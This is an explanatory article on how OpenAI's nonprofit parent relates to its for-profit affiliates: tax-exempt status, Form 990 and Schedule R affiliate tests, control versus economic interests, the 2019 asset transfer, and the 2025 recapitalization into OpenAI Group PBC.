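# Corporate groups around AI nonprofits: affiliates, asset transfers and disclosure rules

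## A nonprofit with companies beneath it

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is a group of companies controlled by a charity. At the end of 2024 the charity had total assets of $14,665,036, almost all of it cash, according to OpenAI's *Form 990, Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for that year. A year later, its holdings in the company alone were worth about $167 billion. The New York Times obtained the return with the second figure, and Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes the newspaper's breakdown of about $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The charity controlled the company at both dates and, by OpenAI's account, had done so since setting it up in 2019.

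So control cannot explain the jump. The charity had exchanged one kind of claim on the company's value for another, and only the new kind appeared on its balance sheet at close to a market price. A few other AI developers also have a nonprofit at the top or began with one, and the same terms apply to all of them. The nonprofit parent is the charity at the top, and an affiliate is any company it controls, directly or through other companies.

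Much of what outsiders can learn about a nonprofit parent comes from Form 990, the annual return that most US tax-exempt organizations file with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). It covers finances, governance, pay and dealings with connected companies. Anyone may ask an organization for its three latest returns, although the organization may withhold its donors' names. The IRS warns that an organization that refuses a request can face daily penalties.

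### What a US charity is

In the United States, "charity" normally means an organization that qualifies under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. According to the IRS, it must exist and operate exclusively for exempt purposes, such as charitable, educational or scientific ones, and none of its earnings may go to a private shareholder or individual. In exchange, it pays no federal income tax on its charitable work, and its donors can deduct their gifts. OpenAI's stated purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity.

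A charity has no owners. It typically issues no stock, so nobody can sell it, collect dividends or keep what remains if it closes. According to the IRS's *Organizational test*, a charity's assets must be permanently dedicated to an exempt purpose. If the charity dissolves, the assets must go to another exempt purpose or to a government for public use. Under the tax regulation in the Code of Federal Regulations (2019), an organization fails the test if its articles would give those assets to its members instead.

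OpenAI's nonprofit has no outside body of owners that can vote out its board, although it ticked yes on its return for 2024 when asked whether it had "members or stockholders". OpenAI explains in an attached schedule that the members are whoever is serving as a director at the time. The members elect the directors, so the board picks its own successors. They also approve changes to the governing documents and certain large transactions.

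Permanent dedication still allows a charity to sell a building, license a patent, exchange one investment for another or pay reasonable salaries. The charity may not let insiders such as directors and officers profit at its expense, which tax lawyers call inurement, or confer a substantial private benefit on anyone else. The IRS says that any inurement, however small, can endanger the tax exemption. Much of the dispute about OpenAI is over whether the charity received enough for what it gave up.

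US law divides charities into private foundations and public charities. The IRS presumes that every 501(c)(3) organization is a private foundation until it shows that it qualifies as a public charity, usually because its money comes from a broad section of the public rather than one rich family. Private foundations face stricter rules. They must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, and they may do almost no business with their own insiders. A foundation and its insiders together may ordinarily hold no more than 20% of a company's voting stock, which matters a great deal to a charity designed to control a company.

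The OpenAI Foundation is a public charity. An organization can qualify as one if at least a third of its support over five years comes from the public, and in its 2024 return the nonprofit calculated 86.75%. That percentage is based on small sums, about $7.7 million in gifts out of $8.9 million in total support since 2020, and some $5 million of the gifts came in 2023. The test compares types of income and ignores the value of what the charity owns, so a huge shareholding does not by itself change the result. The charity's classification did not change with its name in October 2025, though some commentators took the new name as a sign that it had. *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, a paper by Ellen Aprill for UCLA's law school, explains why the classification stayed the same. A charity that fails the support test two years running becomes a private foundation from the start of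 the second year.

### Why put a company under a charity

Section 501(c)(3) does not forbid a charity to own some or all of a business, and universities and hospital systems routinely do. But if a charity runs a business itself, income from activities unrelated to its purpose is taxable, even if the charity spends all of it on charitable work. If those activities become substantial relative to its charitable ones, the charity could also lose its exemption. Selling chatbot subscriptions might or might not count as part of OpenAI's mission. If a separate company sells them and pays its own taxes, the charity does not have to show that the sales serve its mission.

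The separation works only if the law treats the company's activities as the company's own. For tax purposes, a partnership's activities count as those of its partners, so charities usually put a taxable corporation between themselves and the partnership. OpenAI told the IRS that it had structured its subsidiaries so that their activities "would not flow through" to the nonprofit, and it reported no unrelated business income for 2024.

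For an AI lab, though, money is probably the larger reason. A charity can borrow, charge fees or ask for gifts, but it can't sell shares. Gifts to OpenAI's nonprofit in 2024 came to $4,433, far too little to train a frontier model. A company can offer investors a return, and it can offer staff a stake, which a charity competing with Google for researchers cannot. OpenAI's web page *Our structure* gives the same two reasons for the 2025 version of the arrangement: raising capital, and attracting and keeping talent.

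Three of the current and former officers and directors listed on the 2024 return held a form of equity pay called "profits interests" from an affiliate. These are rights to a share of a company's future growth, and they would have paid nothing if the company had closed on the day they were granted. The charity itself had one employee. It spent $12,933 on pay, which covered part of its treasurer's salary, and an affiliate paid the rest.

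The last reason is to protect the charity's assets. If an affiliate loses a lawsuit or cannot pay for its data centers, its creditors can ordinarily claim only the affiliate's assets.

These advantages come with conditions, because a charity that simply lent its name to a profit-making venture would lose its exemption. In the same return, the nonprofit listed the safeguards it relied on. It kept control of the subsidiaries, and their governing documents had to put the charitable purpose ahead of maximizing profits for other participants. Contracts with the charity had to be at arm's length (on terms that unconnected parties would agree on) or better for the charity. The nonprofit also acknowledged that it had no written policy for joint ventures with its own for-profit subsidiaries. This is an odd gap for a group of this size, although according to the form, the tax code does not require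 such a policy.

A few company forms recur in these groups:

- A limited liability company, or LLC, is a business whose owners normally risk only what they put in and can divide votes and profits among themselves almost however they like.
- A partnership is a business with two or more owners who, rather than the business itself, pay the tax on its profits.
- A general partner is the partner who manages a partnership and answers for its debts, while the limited partners put in money and stay out of management.
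- A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose.

A charity can also combine these forms. If it wants to run a partnership without being liable for the partnership's debts, it can create an LLC and make that LLC the general partner. OpenAI did this with OpenAI GP LLC, which was still directly beneath the nonprofit in the 2024 return. A PBC has owners, pays tax and can distribute all its profits to shareholders if its directors judge that this strikes the right balance, though it is easy to mistake for a kind of charity.

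### Control rights and economic interests

An ordinary share gives its holder both a control right, which is the power to choose or remove the people who run the company, and an economic interest, which is a claim on the company's profits or value. Lawyers can separate the two, and in groups with a nonprofit parent they nearly always do.

A hypothetical charity, Harbor Trust, sets up a company called Harbor Labs. The trust keeps all the votes and a right to 5% of the profits, and investors get the other 95%. If Harbor Labs pays out $100 million one year, the investors receive $95 million and the trust receives $5 million. The trust can still dismiss the company's entire board without the investors' consent, because they have no votes.

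Suppose buyers would pay $2 billion for Harbor Labs. The trust's 5% is then worth about $100 million. If the trust renegotiates and ends up with 25%, its holding is worth $500 million, but nobody's votes change. Someone who looked only at the trust's assets would think it had become five times as important to the company, while someone who looked only at the votes would miss the $400 million increase.

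A cap on the investors' returns also makes the trust's share hard to value. Suppose the investors receive 95% of payouts until they have collected $2 billion in total, after which everything goes to the trust. If Harbor Labs pays out $1 billion over its life, the trust gets $50 million. If it pays out $10 billion, the investors get $2 billion and the trust gets $8 billion, or 80% of the total. The value of the trust's share today therefore depends on how likely one thinks the larger payout is.

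Until October 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit held a claim roughly like this. OpenAI told the IRS that the nonprofit had contributed assets at the start and in exchange held "a small investment interest" in the capped-profit companies, plus all profits left after investors and employees reached their caps. The nonprofit received no share of income or loss for 2024 and left the investment lines on its balance sheet empty, so its claim on one of the world's most valuable startups added nothing to the $14.7 million.

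The caps have since gone. Investors, employees and the charity now all hold regular equity that grows in proportion, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* explains. When the exchange closed, the charity had 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC; Microsoft had roughly 27%; and current and former employees and other investors had the remaining 47%. The charity also holds a warrant, a contractual right to more shares later if the share price rises far enough. Despite its minority stake, the charity alone appoints all of the company's directors and can replace them at any time, according to OpenAI.

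People disagree about how strong that power is. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, reads the terms as meaning that only the charity's board can hire the company's directors, but that someone else can also fire them. The two boards also share most of their members. At the closing, every director of the charity except Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety committee, also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI promised that within a year a second director would serve only on the charity's board. In 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, would join its board and be a non-voting observer on the company's.

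A legal right to control a company also does not guarantee control in a crisis. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He returned within five days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave for Microsoft. The board had the votes it needed, but it could not run the company without its staff.

### OpenAI's structure from 2015 to 2026

The main steps were these.

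- 2015: OpenAI's founders set it up as a Delaware nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc.
- 2019: The nonprofit created a capped-profit partnership, OpenAI LP, and moved assets into the for-profit side in return for an economic interest.
- 2023: OpenAI placed layers of holding companies between the nonprofit and the operating business. By the 2024 return the group had 13 affiliates, among them OpenAI Holdings LLC, OpenAI Global LLC and subsidiaries in Ireland, Japan and Singapore.
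- October 28, 2025: OpenAI completed its recapitalization, the exchange of the capped interests for ordinary shares in OpenAI Group PBC, after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation. Its chair, Bret Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, put its stake at about $130 billion.
- May 2026: The trial of a lawsuit by Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, over OpenAI's turn away from its nonprofit form ended in a verdict.
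- June 2026: OpenAI filed confidentially to sell shares to the public, with the timing undecided, according to Inside Philanthropy (2026).
- December 2026: The New York Times reported on the charity's first tax return since the recapitalization, the source of the $167 billion figure.

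## Which entities count as affiliates

An affiliate is a company that the nonprofit parent controls, but US law has no single test of control. Form 990 has one test, and a tax rule about payments from subsidiaries has a narrower one. Accountants, securities regulators and California's AI law use others. OpenAI's nonprofit told the IRS in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 that it controlled its for-profit subsidiaries but had no "controlled entity". For most of the group, both answers can be right because the two questions use different tests.

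The choice of test determines which companies a charity must publicly name and which payment amounts it must report. OpenAI also told the IRS that each of its "related organizations" is legally bound to pursue the charity's mission, but that assurance doesn't cover companies outside the definition.

### The test on the tax return

A charity lists its related organizations on Schedule R of Form 990. Most are parents, subsidiaries or sister organizations with the same controller. The IRS's *Instructions for Schedule R (Form 990)* (2024) define control differently for each kind of entity:

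- A charity controls a corporation if it owns more than 50% of the stock, by voting power or by value.
- It controls a partnership if it owns more than 50% of the profits interests or of the capital interests. The same goes for an LLC that is a partnership for tax purposes.
- It also controls a partnership or LLC if it is one of three or fewer managing partners or managing members, or one of three or fewer general partners in a limited partnership. Its share of the profits does not matter.
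- It controls another nonprofit if it can appoint or remove most of the board, or if most of the board are its own directors, officers, employees or agents.

Under the managing-member rule, a charity that is one of a company's three managers counts as controlling it, even if another manager makes all the decisions. A charity that is one of four managers counts only if it also owns more than half of the company. According to the IRS's *Exempt Organizations Annual Reporting Requirements*, a set of answers from 2012, the rule exists because an organization that is one of three managers typically has control in fact, however little it owns.

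Control can also pass down a chain of companies. When control is based on ownership, the percentages at each level are multiplied together. In one of the IRS examples, a charity owns 80% of a corporation that has a 60% share of a partnership's profits. The charity's share is 80% of 60%, or 48%, so the partnership is not a related organization on the basis of ownership. But if the corporation is also one of the partnership's three general partners, the charity controls the partnership and it counts as related, even if the general partner role carries no share of the profits.

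### The 13 entities on the 2024 return

OpenAI listed these related organizations for 2024, when the capped-profit structure was still in place.

| Entity | Tax treatment | Legal domicile | Direct controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GP LLC | Disregarded | California | The nonprofit |
| OpenAI Holdings LLC | Partnership | California | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI Global LLC | Partnership | California | OpenAI GP LLC |
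| Aestas LLC | Partnership | California | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OpenAI LLC | Corporation | California | OpenAI GP LLC |
| OAI Corporation | Corporation | California | OpenAI Holdings LLC |
| OpenAI International Inc | Corporation | California | OpenAI LLC |
| OpenAI Ireland Limited | Corporation | Ireland | OpenAI LLC |
| OAI Singapore Pte Ltd | Corporation | Singapore | OpenAI LLC |
| OpenAI France SAS | Corporation | France | OpenAI LLC |
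| OpenAI Japan Ltd | Corporation | Japan | OpenAI LLC |
| OpenAI UK Ltd | Corporation | United Kingdom | OpenAI LLC |
| Summerlight Technologies Ltd | Corporation | Canada | OpenAI LLC |

The nonprofit is connected to the three partnerships through OpenAI GP LLC, a company the IRS disregards, meaning it treats the company as part of the charity for tax purposes. For each partnership, OpenAI answered yes when asked whether the nonprofit was a general or managing partner, and left the ownership percentage blank. The apparent reason those three are on the list is therefore the managing-member rule.

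OpenAI LLC is a corporation for tax purposes despite its name, and it controls seven companies, six of them abroad. Summerlight Technologies, which has a Toronto address, is easy to miss because it doesn't carry the OpenAI name and OpenAI entered its domicile as "CA", the same abbreviation it used for California.

The IRS asks for a brief description of each company's main activity and offers "holding company" and "management company" as examples. OpenAI entered "Research and Technology" for all 13 companies on its list, so a reader cannot tell which one sells ChatGPT or which employs the engineers.

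Thirteen is also an undercount. OpenAI's full entry for OpenAI Global is "OpenAI Global LLC & Disregarded SMLLC". An SMLLC is a single-member LLC, a company with one owner, and OpenAI doesn't name this one on the return. The IRS instructions allow this because a disregarded company beneath a related organization generally counts as part of that organization, so one entry could cover any number of them. The unnamed company may be OpenAI OpCo LLC, which is not on the 2024 list but was one of the defendants when The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023.

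OpenAI's *Related Organizations and Unrelated Partnerships* (2022), the Schedule R for 2021, lists three entities. OpenAI GP LLC is directly beneath the nonprofit, a partnership called OpenAI LP is beneath that, and OpenAI LLC is at the bottom. By 2024 OpenAI LP was no longer on the list, and the three partnerships had appeared. OpenAI LLC, under the same tax number, was now directly beneath OpenAI GP LLC. OpenAI LLC's domicile had also changed from Delaware to California, which could be a real move or a clerical error.

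The group gained many companies in those three years, but in both lists the lowest company is three steps below the nonprofit. The schedule traces control rather than ownership, so it may not reflect the layers of holding companies that OpenAI added in 2023. For example, OpenAI Holdings could own a large part of OpenAI Global, but the two would still appear side by side if OpenAI GP LLC managed both.

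### Control without a "controlled entity"

Charities normally pay no tax on the interest, rent and royalties they receive. Without section 512(b)(13) of the tax code, a charity could have a profitable subsidiary pay it a large royalty. The subsidiary would deduct the royalty from its taxable profit, and neither would pay tax on the money. The section prevents this by taxing the charity on such payments when they come from an entity it controls and reduce profit that would be taxable under the unrelated business income rules.

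The test is based on ownership because the concern is who gets the profit. Under the code, as published on GovInfo, control of a corporation means owning more than 50% of its stock, by vote or value. Control of a partnership means owning more than 50% of its profits or capital interests, and the test has no managing-member rule.

If a hypothetical Harbor Trust is the sole manager of a partnership, Harbor Labs, and holds a 5% stake in it, Harbor Labs is a related organization and belongs on the trust's Schedule R. It is not a controlled entity, because the trust's stake is far below half.

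OpenAI's three partnerships fit this pattern, but the nonprofit's share of further profits would have risen to 100% above the caps. The "No" is correct if one measures the nonprofit's interest by its share at the time and ignores what it might receive later. That seems defensible, since nobody knew whether profits would ever reach the caps, though a tax lawyer could argue otherwise. OpenAI also answered "No" when asked whether the nonprofit's rights to income or distributions were disproportionate to its investment. That answer is harder to justify, because the nonprofit had made a small investment and had a claim on everything above the caps.

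OpenAI LLC is harder to explain. For a corporation, Schedule R and section 512(b)(13) use the same basic threshold for control, which is more than half the stock by vote or value. OpenAI named OpenAI GP LLC, which counts as part of the charity, as the direct controller of OpenAI LLC. If that control came from stock, the charity had a controlled entity. OpenAI gave no explanation on the return, but it may have applied the managing-member rule because OpenAI LLC is an LLC under state law, and OpenAI GP LLC may have managed the company while the partnerships owned it. OpenAI LLC's position beneath OpenAI LP in 2021 is consistent with this.

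How an entity is classified affects how much the public learns about its dealings with a charity. On Schedule R, the charity must give dollar amounts for all interest, annuities, rent and royalties it receives from controlled entities, and for any other type of transaction above $50,000 a year with one such entity. For a taxable company that is only a related organization, the charity only has to tick a box. OpenAI entered amounts for its dealings with OpenAI LP in 2021 but entered none for 2024.

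Since the recapitalization, the charity probably can no longer give the same pair of answers for the main company as it did in 2024. OpenAI Group PBC is a corporation, so managing it no longer counts under either test, and the charity's 26% stake is well under half the value. The company is therefore a related subsidiary only if the charity has more than half of the voting power, in which case it is also a controlled entity. Tax lawyers usually measure voting power by the ability to elect directors. OpenAI says the charity alone appoints them, which suggests the answer to both questions is yes. Under Not For Private Gain's reading, someone else can remove those directors, which leaves some room for argument.

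### Accounting, securities law and SB 53

Accountants ask whether a parent should consolidate another company, which means adding the company's revenue, assets and debts to its own as if the two were one business. According to the accounting firm PwC, a nonprofit with a majority voting interest in a for-profit company, other than a limited partnership or similar entity, follows the general consolidation rules. Nonprofits are exempt from a second set of rules, for "variable interest entities", which can require a business to consolidate a company it controls by means other than votes.

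A nonprofit that is the general partner of a for-profit limited partnership is presumed to control it, however small the nonprofit's stake, according to PBMares, another accounting firm. The presumption also applies to LLCs whose governing terms work like those of a limited partnership. Limited partners can overcome it if they have a real power to remove the general partner. According to Deloitte's *FASB Amends the Consolidation Guidance for Not-for-Profit Entities*, a simple majority of the limited partners, or fewer, must be able to use that power. Interests held by the general partner or its allies do not count toward the vote.

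These rules suggest that OpenAI's nonprofit consolidated the three partnerships, unless investors could vote out OpenAI GP LLC. In its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023, the nonprofit said that it was included in consolidated, audited financial statements. For 2024 it said that it was not, and gave no reason. The change might reflect a new view about control or an audit that was unfinished when the nonprofit filed. Outsiders are unlikely to learn the reason from the accounts, because OpenAI told the IRS that it makes no documents public "except as required by law".

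Securities law has a looser test with no fixed percentage. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014), in rules that apply to corporate bonds, defines an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it. Control is the power to direct management and policies "through the ownership of voting securities, by contract, or otherwise". The main rules on selling shares use the same idea, according to *Affiliate Status Under SEC and Nasdaq Rules*, an article on the legal commentary site Mondaq. Lawyers often presume that a company's officers, directors and holders of at least 10% of the votes are affiliates, then check whether the facts rebut this.

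A securities lawyer's list of affiliates for OpenAI Group would differ from the one on Schedule R of the tax return. It would include the charity above the company as well as the subsidiaries below it. It could also include people, such as Sam Altman, whereas Schedule R lists only organizations. The securities list has mattered more since OpenAI filed to go public, because affiliate status affects how people can resell their shares and what they must report.

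California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, borrows its definition of an affiliate from securities law. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, defines an affiliate as anyone who controls a developer, is controlled by it or is under common control with it, directly or through intermediaries. The strictest duties fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue the year before, so a group cannot get under the threshold by training its models in one company and booking its sales in another. The law's definitions section does not define "control". OpenAI would exceed the threshold on any reading of the word, but for a small lab with a rich parent, its meaning could determine whether those duties apply.

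### The OpenAI Startup Fund

The OpenAI Startup Fund invests in young AI companies. It used OpenAI's name and raised money from Microsoft and other outside investors, but Sam Altman legally controlled it until 2024. Control then passed to Ian Hathaway, a partner at the fund. Outsiders learned about Altman's position from securities filings and press coverage.

The 2024 Schedule R does not list the fund, and the omission may well be correct under the IRS test. The fund should be listed only if the nonprofit, or a company under it, owned most of the fund or was one of its few general partners. The rule on sister organizations would apply if Altman had controlled both the fund and the charity, but the charity had nine voting directors at the end of 2024. The fund also fails the section 512(b)(13) test if the group did not own most of it. The accounting presumption would apply to the fund's own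 general partner, so it gives the nonprofit no reason to consolidate the fund.

The fund could still count as an affiliate under the securities test. If a contract let OpenAI choose the fund's investments, or if OpenAI's staff directed them in practice, OpenAI arguably controlled the fund "by contract, or otherwise". The same argument could be made under SB 53, which does not define "control". But neither test produces a public list of affiliates comparable to Schedule R, so a fund that looked to most people like part of OpenAI could be missing from the charity's main public list of its group.

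As a partial safeguard, Form 990 requires a charity to report whether it did business, above certain thresholds, with a company in which its insiders hold more than 35%. OpenAI answered no for 2024. The question covers only the charity's own dealings, so a deal between the fund and OpenAI Global, for example, would not have changed the answer.

### Aestas

The purpose of Aestas LLC, which is also on the list, is unclear. Its entry gives its name, address, tax number and direct controller, along with the usual description, "Research and Technology". Its position in the group would suit a company that pools employees' or investors' stakes, because many people could hold economic interests in it while its manager, OpenAI GP LLC, kept control.

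OpenAI reported on the return that some officers and directors held profits interests from "a related organization". Profits interests are interests in a partnership, and only three partnerships, OpenAI Holdings, OpenAI Global and Aestas, are on the 2024 list. Aestas could therefore be the issuer, but this evidence does not confirm it.

The age of Aestas is also odd. Its tax number, 83-1969811, is close to OpenAI LP's, 83-1960637, which suggests, but does not prove, that the two companies got their numbers at around the same time. Yet OpenAI did not list Aestas for 2021. Aestas might have been outside the nonprofit's control then, or a disregarded part of another company.

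If Aestas pools other people's stakes, it is a related organization because of who manages it, but not a controlled entity, because the nonprofit owns too little of it. It would count as an affiliate under securities law and SB 53, and the accounting presumption would favor consolidating it, but outsiders would still not learn whose money is in it.

### Stargate

OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and the Emirati fund MGX announced Stargate in January 2025 as a new company that would build data centers. Because the announcement came after 2024, Stargate's absence from the 2024 list does not show whether it counts as an affiliate. Whether a joint venture like this belongs on a later return depends on terms that the partners do not have to publish.

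A venture's legal form could matter as much as the size of the stake in it. Suppose an affiliate of the charity owns 40% of a data center venture and runs it day to day. If the venture is a corporation, it stays off the list because 40% is too small a stake. If it is a partnership with three or fewer managing partners, it goes on the list because the IRS counts anyone regularly engaged in running a partnership as a managing partner. The venture would not be a controlled entity in either form. Under the securities test, running the venture might amount to control, unless the other partners could block its main decisions.

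Schedule R has a section for partnerships that a charity does not control. The IRS added it because partnerships can create problems with private benefit and unrelated income, especially when the charity is not in charge. The section applies only if the charity itself is a partner and the venture accounts for more than 5% of the charity's activities, measured by the larger of the charity's total assets and total revenue. For OpenAI's nonprofit, 5% was about $733,000 in 2024 and more than $8 billion a year later, when it had $167 billion in holdings. If the partner is OpenAI Group and not the charity, the section does not apply, however large the venture is.

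### Microsoft

Microsoft owns slightly more of OpenAI Group than the charity does, but far less than half, so it fails the ownership tests for both a related organization and a controlled entity. Its status under securities law is less clear. A holder with more than 10% of the votes is often initially presumed to be an affiliate, but Microsoft could argue that the charity alone chooses the board. SB 53 doesn't settle whether Microsoft is an affiliate, but this makes no difference while OpenAI's own revenue is above the threshold.

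Microsoft accounts for its stake in OpenAI using the equity method, which is for investors with significant influence but no control. It records its share of OpenAI's profit or loss without adding OpenAI's revenue to its own. Investors can therefore roughly estimate OpenAI's losses from Microsoft's accounts, even though Microsoft does not appear on the charity's Schedule R.

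## How intellectual property, staff and revenue move

At the end of 2018, OpenAI's nonprofit was a working research lab with 113 employees, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, an online version of its tax return for that year. Six years later it had one employee, and its affiliates had the researchers, the models and the customers. The nonprofit signed some of this over to them in 2019. Much of the rest never belonged to the nonprofit, because staff built and sold it after they had moved to the affiliates.

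### Intellectual property

An AI lab's intellectual property is mostly code, trade secrets and model weights, which are the numbers a model learns in training. A charity can give an affiliate rights to these in several ways:

- In an assignment, the charity hands over ownership, usually for a price. Afterwards it needs the affiliate's permission to use what it used to own.
- With a license, the charity keeps ownership and lets the affiliate use the property, often for a royalty. It gets the rights back when the license ends. An exclusive license with no end date comes close to an assignment.
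- In a contribution, the charity assigns the property and takes an interest in the affiliate as payment. If the affiliate is a partnership, the exchange usually triggers no tax at the time.

Suppose Harbor Trust owns training software worth $10 million. If it assigns the software to Harbor Labs for cash, it gets only the $10 million. If it licenses the software for 1% of sales, and Harbor Labs one day sells $2 billion a year, the trust gets $20 million a year. If it contributes the software, its return depends on the size of its ownership interest and on whether Harbor Labs ever pays out its profits. A trust that expected Harbor Labs to fail would do best to take the cash.

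Once researchers work for the affiliate, their new code belongs to it from the start, without the charity signing anything. US copyright law treats an employer as the author of whatever its employees write as part of their jobs, and employment contracts normally require staff to assign their inventions too. The affiliate still needs rights to any older code it builds on, but old work loses value fast in AI. GPT-3, released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times as much computing power to develop as GPT-1 had two years earlier, according to OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general. A nonprofit that had kept every right to its 2018 models would probably have owned little that customers wanted by the end of 2020.

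In its return for 2020, OpenAI listed GPT-3 among the nonprofit's own research accomplishments, achieved "through its control of OpenAI, L.P." That fairly describes who was in charge, but it doesn't identify the model's owner, which was presumably the partnership that employed most of the researchers.

### Staff

A charity can arrange for staff to resign and join its affiliate, keep them on its payroll and lend them to the affiliate, or split their pay with the affiliate. It cannot sell staff, because they are not its property. California, where OpenAI is based, does not enforce most noncompete agreements, and OpenAI's researchers could have left for a rival at any time.

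OpenAI moved staff in more than one way. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two co-founders, each earned $175,000 from the nonprofit in 2018 and $29,167 in 2019, according to *Openai Inc*, a page in the news organization ProPublica's database of tax returns. The 2019 sum is two months' pay at the 2018 rate, which suggests they moved around the start of March 2019, the month OpenAI announced the partnership. Other people overlapped between the nonprofit and an affiliate for longer. Christopher Olah, a researcher, received $286,073 from the nonprofit in 2019 and $133,485 from an affiliate.

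By 2020 the nonprofit's payroll was down to 11 people. Two of the technical staff, Jerry Tworek and Jacob Hilton, each spent 20 hours a week on the nonprofit and 20 on the partnership, and the two employers paid them roughly equal amounts.

An affiliate can also give equity to directors and staff who stay at the charity, so their personal wealth depends on the company the charity is supposed to supervise. In a 2025 letter, OpenAI replied to critics who argued that employees had backed Sam Altman in November 2023 to protect the value of their stakes. OpenAI called the claim outrageous and unsupported, and pointed to the years staff had devoted to the mission. Either motive would have led people to sign the employees' letter supporting Altman, so the episode doesn't show which one they had.

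### Revenue

Revenue belongs to whichever company signs the contract with the customer. If a ChatGPT subscriber pays an affiliate, the affiliate has made the sale, and the charity only has an interest in the affiliate. Form 990 has separate lines for income from a charity's own programs and for royalties, and ProPublica shows zero on both for OpenAI's nonprofit in every year from 2016 to 2024. This includes 2020, when OpenAI credited the nonprofit with developing its API, the service that lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own products.

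Money can still reach the charity as rent, royalties, service fees or a share of profits. In 2020 the partnership paid the nonprofit $3,887,133, exactly the sum of the $3,195,448 for shared facilities and $691,685 for shared staff that OpenAI listed alongside it. OpenAI called the payment a reimbursement, which suggests it covered costs without any profit, but gave fair market value ("FMV") as the basis for all three figures. An unconnected landlord would normally want a profit, though the two descriptions are compatible if the nonprofit was simply passing on its own rent at the market rate.

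Most of the money in a growing company never reaches its owners. OpenAI warned investors that it could "re-invest any or all" of its cash flow in research and owed them no profit. The warning applies equally to the charity. If an affiliate spends every dollar on data centers, the charity's right to leftover profits pays nothing that year, even if that right becomes more valuable. The charity's protection is that it controls the affiliate and could in principle order a payout.

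### The transfer to OpenAI LP in 2019

OpenAI described the transfer in one sentence. It said the nonprofit gave the partnership "certain assets" and received a capped equity stake on top of its claim on the residual profits. It also said the stake represented the assets' fair market value, based on an independent valuation that the nonprofit's board had requested. OpenAI did not name the valuer, give the amount or list the assets.

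OpenAI's critics described a larger transfer than OpenAI did. In *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations told California's attorney general that OpenAI had moved its staff, work product and computing resources out of the nonprofit. The two descriptions may cover the same events, since staff are not legally assets and OpenAI could leave them out of a list of assets without hiding anything.

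The tax returns fill in some of the gaps. This is how the nonprofit looked before and after:

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 113 | – | 11 | 1 |
| Pay and benefits | $15,406,921 | $615,645 | $881,719 | $14,076 |
| Total expenses | $51.5 million | $3.3 million | $13.0 million | $7.8 million |
| Gifts received | $49.9 million | $33.6 million | $2.7 million | $4,433 |
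| Property and equipment at year end | $1,597,982 | $159,048 | $129,139 | $0 |

The nonprofit shed nearly all its running costs within a year. (A $10 million grant to another charity, UBI Charitable, accounts for most of its 2020 expenses.) It also shed about 90% of its property and equipment, by book value. Its liabilities fell from $23.8 million in 2018 to $0.3 million, which suggests that the partnership took over some bills and leases. But $15.3 million of the 2018 total was deferred revenue (money received in advance), which the nonprofit may have counted as income in 2019.

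ProPublica also shows two unusual negative figures for 2019. Ordinary salaries were minus $1,264,221, most likely because the partnership repaid wages the nonprofit had advanced. Other revenue was minus $2,647,271, which could be a share of the partnership's losses or a write-off of what the nonprofit gave away.

The nonprofit's accounts are a poor guide to the value of its research. At the end of 2018 it had intangible assets of $31,495, although it had spent about $91 million since 2016 and had received a gift of intellectual property in 2018 that it valued at $600,000. This is normal, because accounting rules make most organizations record research as an expense when they do it, so a lab's most valuable property hardly appears on its balance sheet. As a result, nobody can tell from the returns what the code and models were worth, and the missing valuation is the only known attempt to value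 them at the time.

The nonprofit also recorded little or no value for the interest it received in exchange for its research lab. During 2019 its net assets rose by exactly its revenue minus its expenses, and none of that revenue came from selling assets. Its investment lines were empty at the end of the year.

OpenAI says that the nonprofit's board created the partnership and asked for the valuation. The nonprofit counted six of its eight voting directors as independent at the end of 2018 and four of eight at the end of 2020. Altman and Brockman, both directors, drew pay from the affiliate in 2019. When OpenAI announced the partnership, it promised that only a minority of directors would hold stakes in it, and that those directors would not vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. This rule is sensible for later decisions, but it may not have covered the vote to create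 the partnership, when nobody held a stake yet, though some directors may have expected one. OpenAI's account leaves out who voted and whether anyone stepped aside.

OpenAI also told the attorney general that it had announced the change publicly and reported it to his office. The report it cited was dated November 30, 2020, about 20 months after the announcement.

At least one smaller sale followed in 2020, when the nonprofit sold assets to the partnership for $208,690, which OpenAI again called fair market value. OpenAI didn't describe the assets, but the nonprofit recorded the entire price as a gain, so they had no remaining cost on its books. This is consistent with equipment or research that had already been written off.

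Elon Musk's lawsuit could have led a court to review the 2019 terms, but the jury found that he had sued too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

### Could the nonprofit have paid for the work itself?

OpenAI's defense is that it would otherwise have fallen behind. Its founders had expected donations to cover the research. It told the attorney general that by 2018 the board could see computing costs rising far faster than donations could, while for-profit companies with no charitable mission were investing billions. OpenAI argued that without capital for computing and pay, it would fall behind those companies, and the nonprofit would keep its assets but lose any influence over how AI developed.

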